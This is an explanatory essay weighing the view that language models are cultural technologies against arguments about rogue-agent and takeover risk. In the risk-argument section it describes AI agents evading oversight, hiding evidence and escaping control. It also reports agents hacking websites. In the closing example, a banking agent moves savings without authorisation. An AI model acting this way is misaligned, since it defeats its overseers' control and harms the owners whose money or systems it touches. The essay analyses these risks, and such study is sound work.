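# Language Models as Cultural Technologies and the Question of Catastrophic Risk

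## What does it mean to call a language model a cultural technology?

A large language model is a computer program that extracts statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to produce new text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, answer questions and write software. Specialists disagree about what kind of thing such a program is, and the answer affects which dangers seem worth preparing for.

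To call a language model a cultural technology is to group it with writing, print and search engines, which change how people pass on and use what other people know. The best-known advocates of this view are the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They also compare the models to social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, which coordinate many people by simplifying information about them. Under their cultural-technology framing, people should understand large models as cultural and social technologies and not as intelligent agents. An agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected results and adjusts when something obstructs it; it need not be conscious. People who see language models as an early form of artificial agent expect further training to produce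 agents more capable than any human being, and many of them fear that such agents would pursue goals nobody gave them.

In a talk in Los Angeles that the John Templeton Foundation supported and reported, Gopnik likened the fear of artificial agents to the legend of the golem, a clay creature that comes to life and escapes its makers' control. She prefers the story of stone soup, in which travellers say they can make soup from stones, the villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken, and the soup is excellent. The stones stand for the algorithms, and the villagers stand for the millions of people who wrote the text, labelled the data and rated the answers.

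### Transmission and truth-seeking

By 2022, Gopnik was presenting the idea to general readers. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay that July, which the technology commentator Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, she wrote of the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA, "Intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for understanding them." Later that year, in a column for the Association for Psychological Science, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence* (2022), she compared asking whether GPT-3 is intelligent to asking whether the University of California's library is. A library holds more knowledge than any of its readers, but people don't think the library itself knows anything. The following summer, she defended the claim to computational linguists in her plenary lecture *Large Language Models as Cultural Technologies* (2023).

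The library comparison settles little by itself, since a defender of the first picture will reply that libraries do not write essays. The theory behind it comes from *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), which distinguishes truth-seeking from transmission. A truth-seeking system tries to find out how the world is. It receives data from an external world, builds a model of whatever produced the data, acts on that model, and revises it when the results don't match its predictions. Transmission means faithfully passing a representation from one agent to another, whether or not it is true. Someone who copies out her grandmother's bread recipe is transmitting it, but if she halves the yeast to see what happens and then corrects the recipe, she is seeking truth.

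People need both, but the two can conflict. Yiu and colleagues cite overimitation, in which people who watch a complicated procedure often copy every step, including those that contribute nothing to the result. This can preserve skills that no single learner would have worked out, but it leaves the learner with little idea of which steps matter.

Yiu and colleagues argue that nothing in the training of language models serves truth-seeking. The models pass on, summarise and generalise from what people have already written. They therefore object to calling a model's confident falsehoods "hallucinations", because the word implies that the model otherwise tells true from false. On their account, a model produces a likely continuation of the text whether it names a real court ruling or invents one.

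They allow that transmission can produce some novelty. A person who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one, without having seen it done. This is interpolation, a small step within existing knowledge. Innovation, in their sense, requires going well beyond that knowledge, which they think usually takes contact with the world.

The distinction concerns processes, so a system's output does not directly reveal which side it falls on. A student's correct exam answer may come from memory or from understanding. For this reason, Yiu and colleagues ran controlled experiments on children and models instead of relying on impressive conversations. The distinction also does not separate people from machines, since the researchers placed some AI systems nearer the truth-seeking side, especially robots and other systems that learn by reinforcement.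 This kind of training makes outputs more likely when they receive a higher score. In 2023 the researchers judged those systems extremely limited compared with a child and very different from the typical language model. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning to train language models, so these systems are now a bigger problem for the view that language models are cultural technologies than they were in 2023.

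### The argument of the *Science* article

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues carried the idea from psychology into social science. They kept the comparison with print and added one with markets and bureaucracies.

The idea that a language model is a cultural technology starts from how the model works. A language model takes text that people wrote, breaks it into pieces, and estimates how probable different sequences of those pieces are. The result is a summary in the sense that it holds a great many of the text's patterns in one manageable object.

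Every such summary loses information. Farrell and colleagues call these summaries "lossy", meaning that they are incomplete and selective, and that the original cannot be recovered from them. Coarse-graining is a general term for summarizing something complex by keeping some features and discarding the rest.

Suppose frost damages the harvest in Brazil, dockers strike at a port, iced coffee becomes fashionable in Seoul, and the price of coffee rises by a fifth. A café owner in Leeds needs only the new price to respond, by buying less or charging more, even if she has never heard of the frost. Farrell and colleagues take this point about prices from the economist Friedrich Hayek. But the café owner cannot tell from the price which of these events caused the rise, and countless other combinations of events would have produced the same one. The price may also omit costs that buyers and sellers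 do not bear, such as the damage from carbon emitted in shipping the coffee.

A census similarly reduces people to categories. Suppose the form has a box for "one-person household". A student in a rented room, a widow whose daughter lives next door and a man whose wife works abroad all tick it. Officials can then count such households by district and plan housing for them, which they couldn't do with a few million life stories. But the count doesn't show that the widow's daughter lives next door. Discarding detail sometimes does serious harm. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks before 2008, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the crisis was building.

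People accept these losses because a summary lets them do things they cannot do with the original. A library catalogue mostly helps people find books, but people can also add up and compare prices or categories, and base decisions on them, across a whole economy or population. Farrell and colleagues contend that large models make similar uses of written and visual culture possible. A user can have a model condense ornate prose into plain language or restate a simple argument in flowery metaphors, and the model is in effect reworking the accumulated writing of millions of people. They call the models social as well as cultural technologies because the models can reorganise this material as well as retrieve it.

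Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. On their account, the applicant is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers, even though the exchange looks like a conversation with one assistant. Those people worked out conventions such as the respectful opening and the paragraph on relevant experience, and the model returns a blend of them. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in the situations most common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. An applicant for an office job can therefore expect a serviceable letter, but an applicant for a post as a lighthouse keeper may get much the same letter with only the job details changed.

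Calling a language model a cultural technology is a claim about what it is, which Farrell and colleagues keep separate from claims about its effects. Steam and electricity changed culture without being cultural technologies, while Wikipedia is a cultural technology whose effects may be limited. They think that being a cultural technology "increases rather than decreases" AI's potential impact, given print's role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.

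Farrell and colleagues also offer an explanation of why a chatbot looks like an agent. Large social systems are hard to think about, so people turn them into characters, as when they treat a market or a state as though it had a mind. Storytellers have always passed on information through invented agents, and they call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. This is a plausible account of why people are tempted to see chatbots as agents, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so, because people would tell the same stories about a system that really did choose its actions by their results.

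### How developers make a model

Much of the dispute depends on which stage of a model's training one has in mind. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing, and its internal numbers are adjusted to improve the predictions. This produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any document but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since questions often come in lists.

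Next, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they rated highly more likely. This step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, accounts for much of a chatbot's helpful manner. Yiu and colleagues suggest that it may itself be a method of cultural transmission, since it passes the raters' judgements into the model. They add that outsiders know very little about what feedback the systems receive.

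Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score, or reward, comes from an automatic check rather than a person's opinion. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that must pass a set of tests. It makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. People still choose the problems and write the checks. But the model can be rewarded for solving a problem without having seen a human solution, and training can favor a method that no person ever wrote down if it passes the check.

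The last step is deployment, which changes how the model works even when the model itself stays the same. In a simple chat, the model produces text and a person decides what to do with it. In agentic deployment, software runs the model in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a web browser or a programming environment, receives the result, and chooses its next step. For the job applicant, the model could now look up the employer, write the letter, fill in the online form, receive an error message about the date format, correct the date, and submit the form again.

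The cultural-technology framing fits pretraining best and training on human feedback fairly well, and Farrell and colleagues concentrate on these two stages. Their only remark about newer models that reason at length before answering is that even these regularly begin from dialogue with human users. That is true, but an employee's work also begins from someone else's request, so this doesn't settle whether such a system is an agent.

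### The argument for rogue-agent risk

The later stages are where the opposing worry begins. Catastrophic risk covers any risk of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or permanent loss of human control. Engineered diseases and wars belong to it, whoever starts them. Rogue-agent risk is the part of it that comes from an AI system pursuing ends its makers and users did not intend. The argument for taking it seriously needs about five premises:

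1. Developers are turning large models into agents, by training them to achieve results and by running them in loops with tools.
2. Training rewards whatever scores well, which is not always what the designers meant. An agent may therefore come to pursue ends that merely went along with high scores.
3. Human control gets in the way of many such ends, so a capable agent will often do better by evading oversight, acquiring resources and hiding what it has done.
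4. AI systems will become much more capable than people at almost everything, perhaps soon, because they will take over the research that improves AI.
5. Once people had lost control of such a system, they could not get it back.

If all five premises are true, building such systems risks a permanent loss of human control, and possibly the deaths of most people. This conclusion is alarming even if the premises are only probable.

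Paul Christiano has given a prominent recent statement of the argument. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) described him as having long believed that the technology would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. In November he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He added that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

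Christiano explains his reasoning most clearly in his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026). Developers train agents by reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can", and he thinks this could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence in pursuit of goals correlated with reward. He says recent incidents make this more than a theoretical possibility. He bases the fourth premise on a feedback loop. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, each improvement yields more and better automated researchers, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has seen in nearly a decade. He calls the evidence for a loop this strong very uncertain.

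Christiano's September statement put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In a podcast interview two months later, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he called it "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers do not slow down. His reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. He was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. These are one well-placed person's personal estimates, and he had said that the September figures were not based on a precise model.

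Farrell and colleagues reject the first premise. They write that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and that more data and computing power will not change that. They grant that an artificial system could in principle have an agent's capacities, since brains do, but hold that language models are no more such systems than library card catalogues were. The second and third premises are about agents, so they do not apply if no large model is one. The framing also gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise, because Yiu and colleagues deny that language models are innovators, and a system that could only recombine what people already know would have trouble overtaking them at research.

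Farrell and colleagues reason mainly from pretraining, while Christiano reasons from the reinforcement learning that follows it. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik would reconsider her view if a system could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result. A coding model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a different fix already does this in a small way, if the inside of a computer counts as part of the external world.

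## Do the framing's authors deny the risk of rogue AI or set it aside?

They do some of both. In their joint *Science* article, they deny that large models are the kind of thing that could go rogue but leave open whether some other AI system might. They differ more when they write separately. Shalizi ridicules the fear, Gopnik is sceptical but willing to wait for evidence, Farrell mostly complains about what people choose to discuss, and Evans now writes about AI agents as an established fact.

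### Four strengths of claim

Critics who think the framing dismisses catastrophic risk and defenders who think it only broadens the discussion can both find sentences to quote. There are four different claims involved, and the two sides are usually quoting different ones.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it implies about rogue-agent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Large models bring social and cultural harms that belong on any list of AI's dangers. | Nothing. The risk could be large or small. |
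| Postponing | AI systems that could go rogue may exist one day, but they are a separate topic from today's models. | The question can wait. |
| Distraction | Talk of superintelligent agents draws attention away from more important problems. | The risk deserves less attention than it gets. |
| Exclusion | Large models are the wrong kind of thing to have ends of their own. | Large models pose no such risk, however good they become. |

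Suppose someone asks a city engineer about earthquakes. She might reply that floods matter too, that earthquakes can wait until the flood wall is finished, that talk about earthquakes is taking money from flood protection, or that the city isn't on a fault. Only the last reply is about the earthquake risk itself, and if it is true, she hardly needs the others.

Exclusion plays the same role in the argument about AI. If it is correct, nobody needs to estimate how likely a language model is to act against its developers. It is also the easiest of the four claims to refute, because a single model that clearly pursued its own goals would disprove it. The other three are partly judgements about priorities, and a person can hold them while believing that the risk is real.

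### All four claims in one article

The *Science* article contains all four, sometimes within a few lines of each other. Most of the article is adding, and someone who fears rogue AI can accept everything it adds. Farrell and colleagues expect that large models may displace knowledge workers, spread misinformation and make culture more uniform. They also warn that the few companies that own the models may keep the gains at the expense of the people whose writing the models depend on. Earlier technologies raised similar worries, and societies responded with institutions such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

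The authors postpone the question of rogue AI in a passage about robots and other truth-seeking systems, which they judged in 2025 to be very far from human capacities. They write that people can debate "how much to worry now" about more capable successors, but that this is "very different" from asking what large models do "at present and in the immediate future". Taken literally, this position is mild enough that a reader could accept it and still conclude that people should worry a great deal now. But the authors name no development that would end the postponement, and what was the immediate future in March 2025 is now largely the present.

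Near the end, they write that the story of large models as superintelligent agents gets the models' nature wrong and, "more importantly", "actively distracts from the real problems and opportunities". They therefore rank the practical complaint above the theoretical one. The word "real" also suggests that the danger of rogue AI is not real, which goes further than adding other harms to the list. They direct the complaint at optimists about superintelligence as well as pessimists. They don't measure where attention goes, so their claim about distraction is a hypothesis about public debate.

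The authors distinguish large models from intelligent agents more sharply in the body of the article than in the abstract. In the abstract, they write that people should not view the models "primarily" as intelligent agents, which leaves room for a model to be mainly a cultural technology and partly an agent. In the body, they drop this qualification and call the models "fundamentally different" from agents.

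The authors can consistently rule out one danger and postpone discussing another, because the two claims concern different systems. On this view, language models will never be agents, while robots or their descendants might be. But this position depends on a clear border between the two groups. If developers make agents out of large models by training them further and connecting them to tools, the systems the authors have left for later will be built from the models they ruled out as agents.

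They deny that more data and computing power will produce agents, but a critic can accept this and still expect new training methods to produce them.

### Feral catalogues and golems

Shalizi (2025) states the exclusion claim most bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a blog post he wrote a month after the article appeared. He recalls learning to use a card catalogue, the drawers of index cards that once listed where to find a library's books. He writes that people can worry if they like that language models will grow into uncontrollable intelligences, but he might as well have had "nightmares about card catalogs going feral".

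The *Science* article used card catalogues only as an example, but in the blog post Shalizi uses the comparison to judge people who are afraid. He asks readers not to blame his co-authors for the post and calls them, unlike himself, "constructive scholars", so it would be unfair to attribute the joke to all four.

Shalizi argues that a prompt picks out some of the statistical patterns a model has learned from its training text. A model given the opening of a ghost story returns the sort of text that tends to follow such openings. When told to be an agent, it returns the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, and Shalizi says this is not the same as being an agent.

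Shalizi adds that the models lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and runs the heating until the two match. He sees nothing in a language model that corresponds to the setting. In a footnote, he half-seriously considers one candidate. A model left running forever would gradually lose all trace of its prompt and settle into a fixed long-run mixture of text, so one could say that its goal is to return to that mixture. He admits that this is not what people have in mind when they worry about AI's goals.

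If this account of language models is complete, they pose almost no rogue-agent risk. But another of his footnotes suggests it isn't. He writes that developers can deliberately train a model towards patterns different from those of the original text, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback does this to some extent. He thinks the possibilities are huge. His example is harmless, a hobbyist's image generator that depicts an invented world and has learned mostly from its own earlier pictures. But the concession extends beyond such cases. Once training can move a model away from what people wrote, the fact that it began by imitating them no longer shows that it has no goals.

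Shalizi also thinks that talk of superintelligence is a modern myth with some bad mathematics attached. He complains that people who believe in it go from "this function increases" to "this function goes to infinity", and sometimes to infinity in a finite time. That is a mistake, since 1 − 1/*t* rises for as long as *t* grows but never reaches 1. But his objection works only against arguments that make this mistake, and people could lose control of AI without any quantity becoming infinite. It would be enough for a system to be better than its overseers at the few things that matter for keeping control, such as finding flaws in software or persuading people.

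Gopnik is milder in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025. She told the economist Tyler Cowen that the golem story, which "always works out badly", misleads people. She said a new intelligent agent is no great event, because anyone who gets a kitten has one, and it "probably won't change the world too much". But she said a new cultural technology such as print changes the world radically, "for good or for ill".

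The kitten is a useful example because it separates agency from power, which people who fear AI tend to treat as one thing. A kitten has plenty of agency but very little power, while a printing press is very powerful without having any agency. But something can have both, as an army does, and the worry about rogue AI is about a system that has both.

In her interview with Cowen, at least, Gopnik offered no reassurance about extinction. Neither of them raised the subject, and she did not estimate the risk of any catastrophe. The Templeton Foundation's readers may still think she is offering reassurance, because it introduces her view after describing fears that AI will overpower and destroy humanity.

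When Cowen objected that the newest models reason and make small discoveries, Gopnik replied that they reproduce patterns of reasoning from human text, but added, "we don't know. We'll actually see what happens." She described herself as "pretty skeptical" because she has spent years studying how two-year-olds solve problems by experimenting on the world, and language models are poor at that.

Evidence could therefore overturn Gopnik's version of the exclusion claim, because it rests on what the models can't do yet, and that list may shrink as they improve. Shalizi's version rests on what the models are, and no amount of improvement would make a card catalogue go rogue. Gopnik was still making her claim the following summer in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026), which adds the story of a digital child to those of the golem and the stone soup to explain what AI still can't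 do.

### Farrell's quarrel with two forecasts

Farrell is more concerned with which future people argue about. His *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), a revised lecture to Italian political scientists, contrasts his view with two well-known forecasts.

The first is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In it, companies use AI to speed up AI research, and the resulting systems surpass humans within a few years. The systems find a way to escape control, perhaps by exploiting the rivalry between the United States and China. In the worse of its endings, machines spread through the solar system and keep a few human-like creatures almost as pets.

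In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did, because organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new tool. Air traffic control, for example, still relies in many places on technology from the mid-20th century. They also doubt that a superintelligent system could manipulate people by predicting them far better than anyone else can. They argue that trained human forecasters using fairly simple software are already nearly as accurate as it is possible to be.

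Farrell says that the two camps disagree about "speed and shoggoths", meaning how soon AI will have widespread effects and whether it will have a disastrous agenda of its own. Shoggoths are shapeless servants who rebel against their masters in a story by H. P. Lovecraft, and AI engineers borrowed the name for whatever might lie beneath a chatbot's polite manner.

He joins neither camp and calls his view "its own thing" rather than a compromise between them. Following Shalizi's 2010 essay, he argues that the overwhelming transformation people expect from AI began with the Industrial Revolution and is still going on. He sees mechanised factories, electricity, computers and AI as stages of it, and markets and bureaucracies as shoggoths that people already live among. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may have large social effects, but he thinks they have few specific arguments about what those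 effects will be. He wants social scientists to supply those arguments.

Farrell remarks that visions of machines turning the earth into paperclips are "not nearly weird enough" to capture what is already happening. He is referring to a thought experiment about an AI that, told to make paperclips, uses up everything else in the world to do it. His complaint is that the story describes the present poorly, so the remark is closer to calling the story a distraction, even though it sounds like a call to worry about paperclips and much more. That complaint tells us little about the size of the risk, because a story that is useless as a description of 2025 could still be correct about 2035.

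He is more candid elsewhere in the lecture, where he writes that the social upheavals that interest him will look like "irrelevant froth" to anyone convinced by *AI 2027*, since the question would be whether there will be any human beings in a couple of decades. He is right, and so deciding which danger deserves more attention requires some view of how likely the scenario is.

Farrell doesn't argue that point. He says he starts from "different priors", and he traces the scenario to Lovecraft and to a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He likes this kind of history, and in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) he reprints his admiring review of a book by Adam Becker, which begins with the ambitions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. An origin in science fiction is a reason to examine an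 idea carefully, but it can't show that the idea is false, since novelists also wrote about landing on the Moon before anyone did it.

The literary scholar Ted Underwood shows that someone can accept the cultural-technology framing without the exclusion claim. In *A more interesting upside of AI*, written in mid-2025, he considers whether today's models could lead to general intelligence and answers, "I don't know who's right," adding that he doesn't much care. He argues, borrowing the point from the linguist Christopher Manning, that humans are not vastly more intelligent than bonobos and that language gave them their power over the planet. A machine that lets people map and edit culture would then be powerful whether or not it had a mind.

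Underwood gives an early, comic example of such editing. Researchers at Anthropic mapped the inner workings of a version of Claude and strengthened one small part, which made the model steer every conversation towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Underwood expects people to use language models as ideological weapons, as they used pamphlets after the invention of printing, and he grants that a model's makers might manage to manipulate the wider culture. He writes that a future in which people can edit culture "could be very dark", but he wrote the essay to explain why it might also be exciting.

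In that dark future, people do the harm. Underwood doubts that "super-intelligence" is the right way to think about AI's social effects, for a political reason. Important decisions need several independent parties who can argue with each other and can't delete each other, and he doesn't expect societies to grant that standing to software that anyone can copy with two keystrokes. This is a good reason to think that people won't willingly put an AI system in charge of a funding agency or a court, but it has little bearing on a system that acts without permission, which is the case that worries people like Christiano.

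### Many agents instead of one

Evans has moved furthest from the language of the *Science* article. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) a year after the article, as members of a research team at Google. They cite the article for the idea that a language model holds human social intelligence in an external form. But they also write that AI agents can copy themselves, give the copies separate parts of a task and recombine the results. They expect a society in which "most of those minds will be non-biological", and they conclude that the intelligence explosion "is already here".

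Their move from one position to the other draws on research into reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. In an earlier study, the team found that the working of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, resembles a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. When the researchers encouraged this debate, they found evidence that it contributed to the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Base models also developed more of this behavior when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. Evans and his co-authors infer that reasoning is social even inside a single model. They still hold that AI is made of social material, but no longer think this prevents it from being an agent.

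They still reject the usual picture of superintelligence as a single enormous mind that improves itself until it dominates everything. They call this picture "almost certainly wrong" and say it leads to policies for "preventing a technology that may never exist". This argues that superintelligence is a distraction, but more cautiously than in 2025, because "may never" leaves open the possibility that the technology will exist.

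The danger of losing control remains even if intelligence is spread across billions of minds instead of one. Evans and colleagues observe that a corporation or a state acts with a collective agency that none of its members can fully control, and they foresee something similar among billions of people and machines. They describe this calmly, as a stage in evolution, but someone worried about catastrophic risk could read the same passage as a fair description of the danger.

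They do propose a safeguard, which they call institutional alignment. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles a parent correcting a child, and that nobody can correct billions of agents that way. Societies rely on roles and rules rather than on everyone's virtue. In a courtroom, for example, "judge" and "jury" are defined positions that different people can fill. Under the proposal, AI systems would hold some roles of this kind and people would hold others. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check the risk assessments of another branch of government.

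This is a safety programme, and only someone who believed in artificial agents would need one. Its weakness is that the AI doing the auditing may not be independent of the AI being audited. A court depends on the judge and jury not sharing the defendant's interests. If the two AIs are copies of one model, or were trained in similar ways, both may have the fault the audit should catch.

### After the results of autumn 2026

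Shalizi and Farrell, two of the framing's authors, responded directly in October 2026, after AI systems had produced the mathematical results that alarmed Christiano. Their essay, *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), first appeared in the *Economist*. They accept that AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics and hacked into other people's websites, and that this embarrasses sceptics who thought the models fit for little more than elaborate spellchecking. They are equally critical of enthusiasts who expect "machine gods", including those who hope to align the new intelligence with human values while it is young. They propose that modern AI is a technological version of the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great's conquests.

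Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, explains that the model holds a compressed plan of written culture, including much practical knowledge. An ordinary program, called a harness, runs the loop that connects the model to its tools. An agent can therefore combine mathematical ideas and test the result with a proof checker, or try a series of hacking techniques and detect whether one gives it access.

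Farrell still says that he and Shalizi do not treat AI as an individual intelligence in the making, "because it really isn't". Yet his account of how agents work differs greatly from Shalizi's description of a model with less of a goal than a thermostat. A program that detects that its break-in has failed and tries another way in is responding to the difference between a result and a target, wherever the target came from. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because Shalizi was describing a model alone and Farrell is describing a model in a harness. But people now use models in harnesses, so that is the case that matters for risk.

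Farrell also comes closer to a warning here. He calls the whole business "a very chancy enterprise" and says that AI can even become a myth that mobilises itself. The comparison with Homer is less comforting than the one with a library's index cards, because a song with no intentions can still inspire someone like Alexander, whose armies killed a great many people.

A few days later he returned to the subject of distraction with a more specific complaint. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, reports his view that researchers at AI companies are so preoccupied with bringing new intelligent beings into the world that they fixate on alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match people's, and neglect duller matters such as basic cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is an odd example for his purpose, because it also guards against rogue AI. A model trying to escape its makers would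 use the same security holes as a thief trying to steal it.

Farrell's website also lists *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart*, an essay he wrote with Gopnik and Evans, posted in November 2026. No separate statement on rogue AI by Gopnik or Evans is known from the weeks after the October results. Gopnik had told Cowen a year earlier that she would be impressed by an AI that designed experiments and discovered something new about the world. It is not yet known whether a machine's proof of an open theorem comes close enough to that to change her mind.

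## Can a cultural technology also be an agent?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that it is "a category error" to see large models as early forms of agents with their own motives. This means treating something as a kind of thing it could not be, as when someone asks how much the number seven weighs.

The reasoning that leads from the framing to the conclusion that language models can't go rogue has six steps:

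1. Large models are cultural and social technologies.
2. No cultural or social technology is an agent.
3. Therefore, large models are not agents.
4. If a large model is not an agent, neither is a system built around it.
5. Only an agent can pursue ends that its makers and users did not intend.
6. Therefore, neither large models nor the systems built around them pose any rogue-agent risk.

Farrell and colleagues do not list the steps like this, and people seldom state the fourth. But the conclusion depends on it, because so many models are now parts of larger systems.

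Premise 2 requires the two categories to be mutually exclusive. If they are not, a model could belong to both, just as a violin can be an antique because of its age and a musical instrument because of its use. A thing is a cultural technology because of how it affects the passing on of knowledge, and an agent because of how it selects its actions, so being a cultural technology does not rule out being an agent.

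The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald separate the claim that language models are cultural technologies from the claim that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Their version of the view, set out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), combines both claims. They call it "bibliotechnism", from the Greek words for "book" and "skill", and remark that the second claim requires expanding Gopnik's position. Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025) describes four versions of the framing. One of them treats models as players of roles and casts doubt on any strict division between agents and everything else.

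Some of the framing's own examples also make premise 2 doubtful. A central bank is part of bureaucracy, which Farrell and colleagues count as a social technology. When prices rise too fast, the bank raises interest rates, checks the next figures, and raises rates again if the first increase wasn't enough. It thus chooses actions by their expected results and adjusts to obstacles. Farrell and Shalizi would disagree, since they hold that markets and bureaucracies lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality. They could say that the officials choose and the bank merely organises them.

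Part of the trouble is the word "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues that AI researchers never agreed on a definition and that language models have made the confusion worse. Farrell and colleagues set a high standard for intelligent agents, which must perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design novel goals. On that standard, premise 2 is plausible but premise 5 is false, because a system could do something its makers did not intend by pursuing an old goal in an unwelcome way. On a lower standard, where an agent only has to select actions by their results, premise 5 is plausible but premise 2 is not. The argument seems to work only if "agent" changes meaning between the two premises.

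So calling language models a cultural technology isn't enough to show that they are not agents. An argument for that also has to address how the models operate, as Shalizi's does.

### Shalizi's case that models have no goals

Shalizi's argument is easiest to follow from the steps by which a model writes. He sets them out in an online notebook, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). The program takes the most recent stretch of text, called the context, and divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then gives every possible next token *s* a weight *z*ₛ, and the program draws one at random with probability

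P(*s* | context) ∝ exp(β*z*ₛ).

The number β controls how strongly the draw favours heavily weighted tokens. When β is zero, every token is equally likely. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the context, drops the oldest one if the context is full, and repeats the process.

A prompt only supplies the context in this procedure. In statistical terms, it conditions the draw, which is why Shalizi thinks telling a model to be an agent does not make it one.

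The procedure also has no target setting and measures nothing outside the text, which fits Shalizi's remark that the models lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has. He does grant that kind of goal to the lac repressor, a genetic switch in bacteria that controls whether the cell makes the enzymes for digesting lactose. Farrell and Shalizi add in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers". Developers use an optimizer to adjust a model's internal numbers during training, but that doesn't make the finished model an optimizer.

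A point about memory in the notebook also strengthens the case. If the ones in a string of zeros and ones always come in runs of even length, predicting the next digit only requires remembering whether the current run's length is odd or even so far, which takes one bit. Shalizi observes that a language model doesn't carry such a bit forward. It looks back over the context each time, so it can't tell whether the length is odd or even once the run is longer than the context. A goal also has to last from one action to the next, and a model by itself can only keep one in the text.

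Shalizi had not softened his position by March 2026. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, his slides for a workshop on cultural AI, he describes generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis and concludes that it is "mechanized/prosthetic tradition" (Shalizi, 2026).

This account is persuasive for a model that produces text for someone to read. The comparison to a card catalogue is debatable, but it is hard to find anything in the procedure that sets a goal the way a thermostat's dial sets a temperature.

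### The same sentence in a story and at a bank

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a scene about a crooked accountant, and the model writes, "Transfer the funds." The novelist reads the line and perhaps deletes it. No money moves, and she decides what the model receives next.

Now suppose a small company connects the same model to its bank accounts and asks it to pay a roofer's bill of £4,200.

1. The harness that runs the loop gives the model a context containing the request, the bill and a list of commands the bank accepts.
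2. The model calculates its probabilities as before and writes "Transfer the funds", with the amount and the roofer's account number in the required format.
3. The harness recognises a command and sends it to the bank.
4. The bank refuses, because the current account holds only £3,000.
5. The harness adds the refusal to the context. The model now has to continue a text in which somebody is trying to pay a roofer and has just run out of money, and a likely continuation is to move £1,200 from savings.
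6. The bank accepts the command. The model writes the first command again, and this time the payment goes through.

If the owner had set the savings aside for a tax bill, she now has a problem that nobody intended. No one told the model to touch the savings, and no programmer wrote a rule for what to do when the current account was short. If the bank had accepted the first payment, the savings would have stayed where they were.

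The model does the same kind of mathematics in both cases, but in the second, software carries out the output and returns the result as the next input. This supplies the missing parts of the thermostat. The request is the setting, the bank's reply is the thermometer, and the transfers are the heater. The goal also persists, because the request stays in the context from one step to the next.

Shalizi could reply that the model is still only conditioning on text. That is true, but here conditioning on text is how the system adjusts. An error message changes the probabilities of the next command, much as a cold room changes what a thermostat does. It also doesn't help much to say that the model merely writes what would follow a description of an agent, because the bank carries out the command either way.

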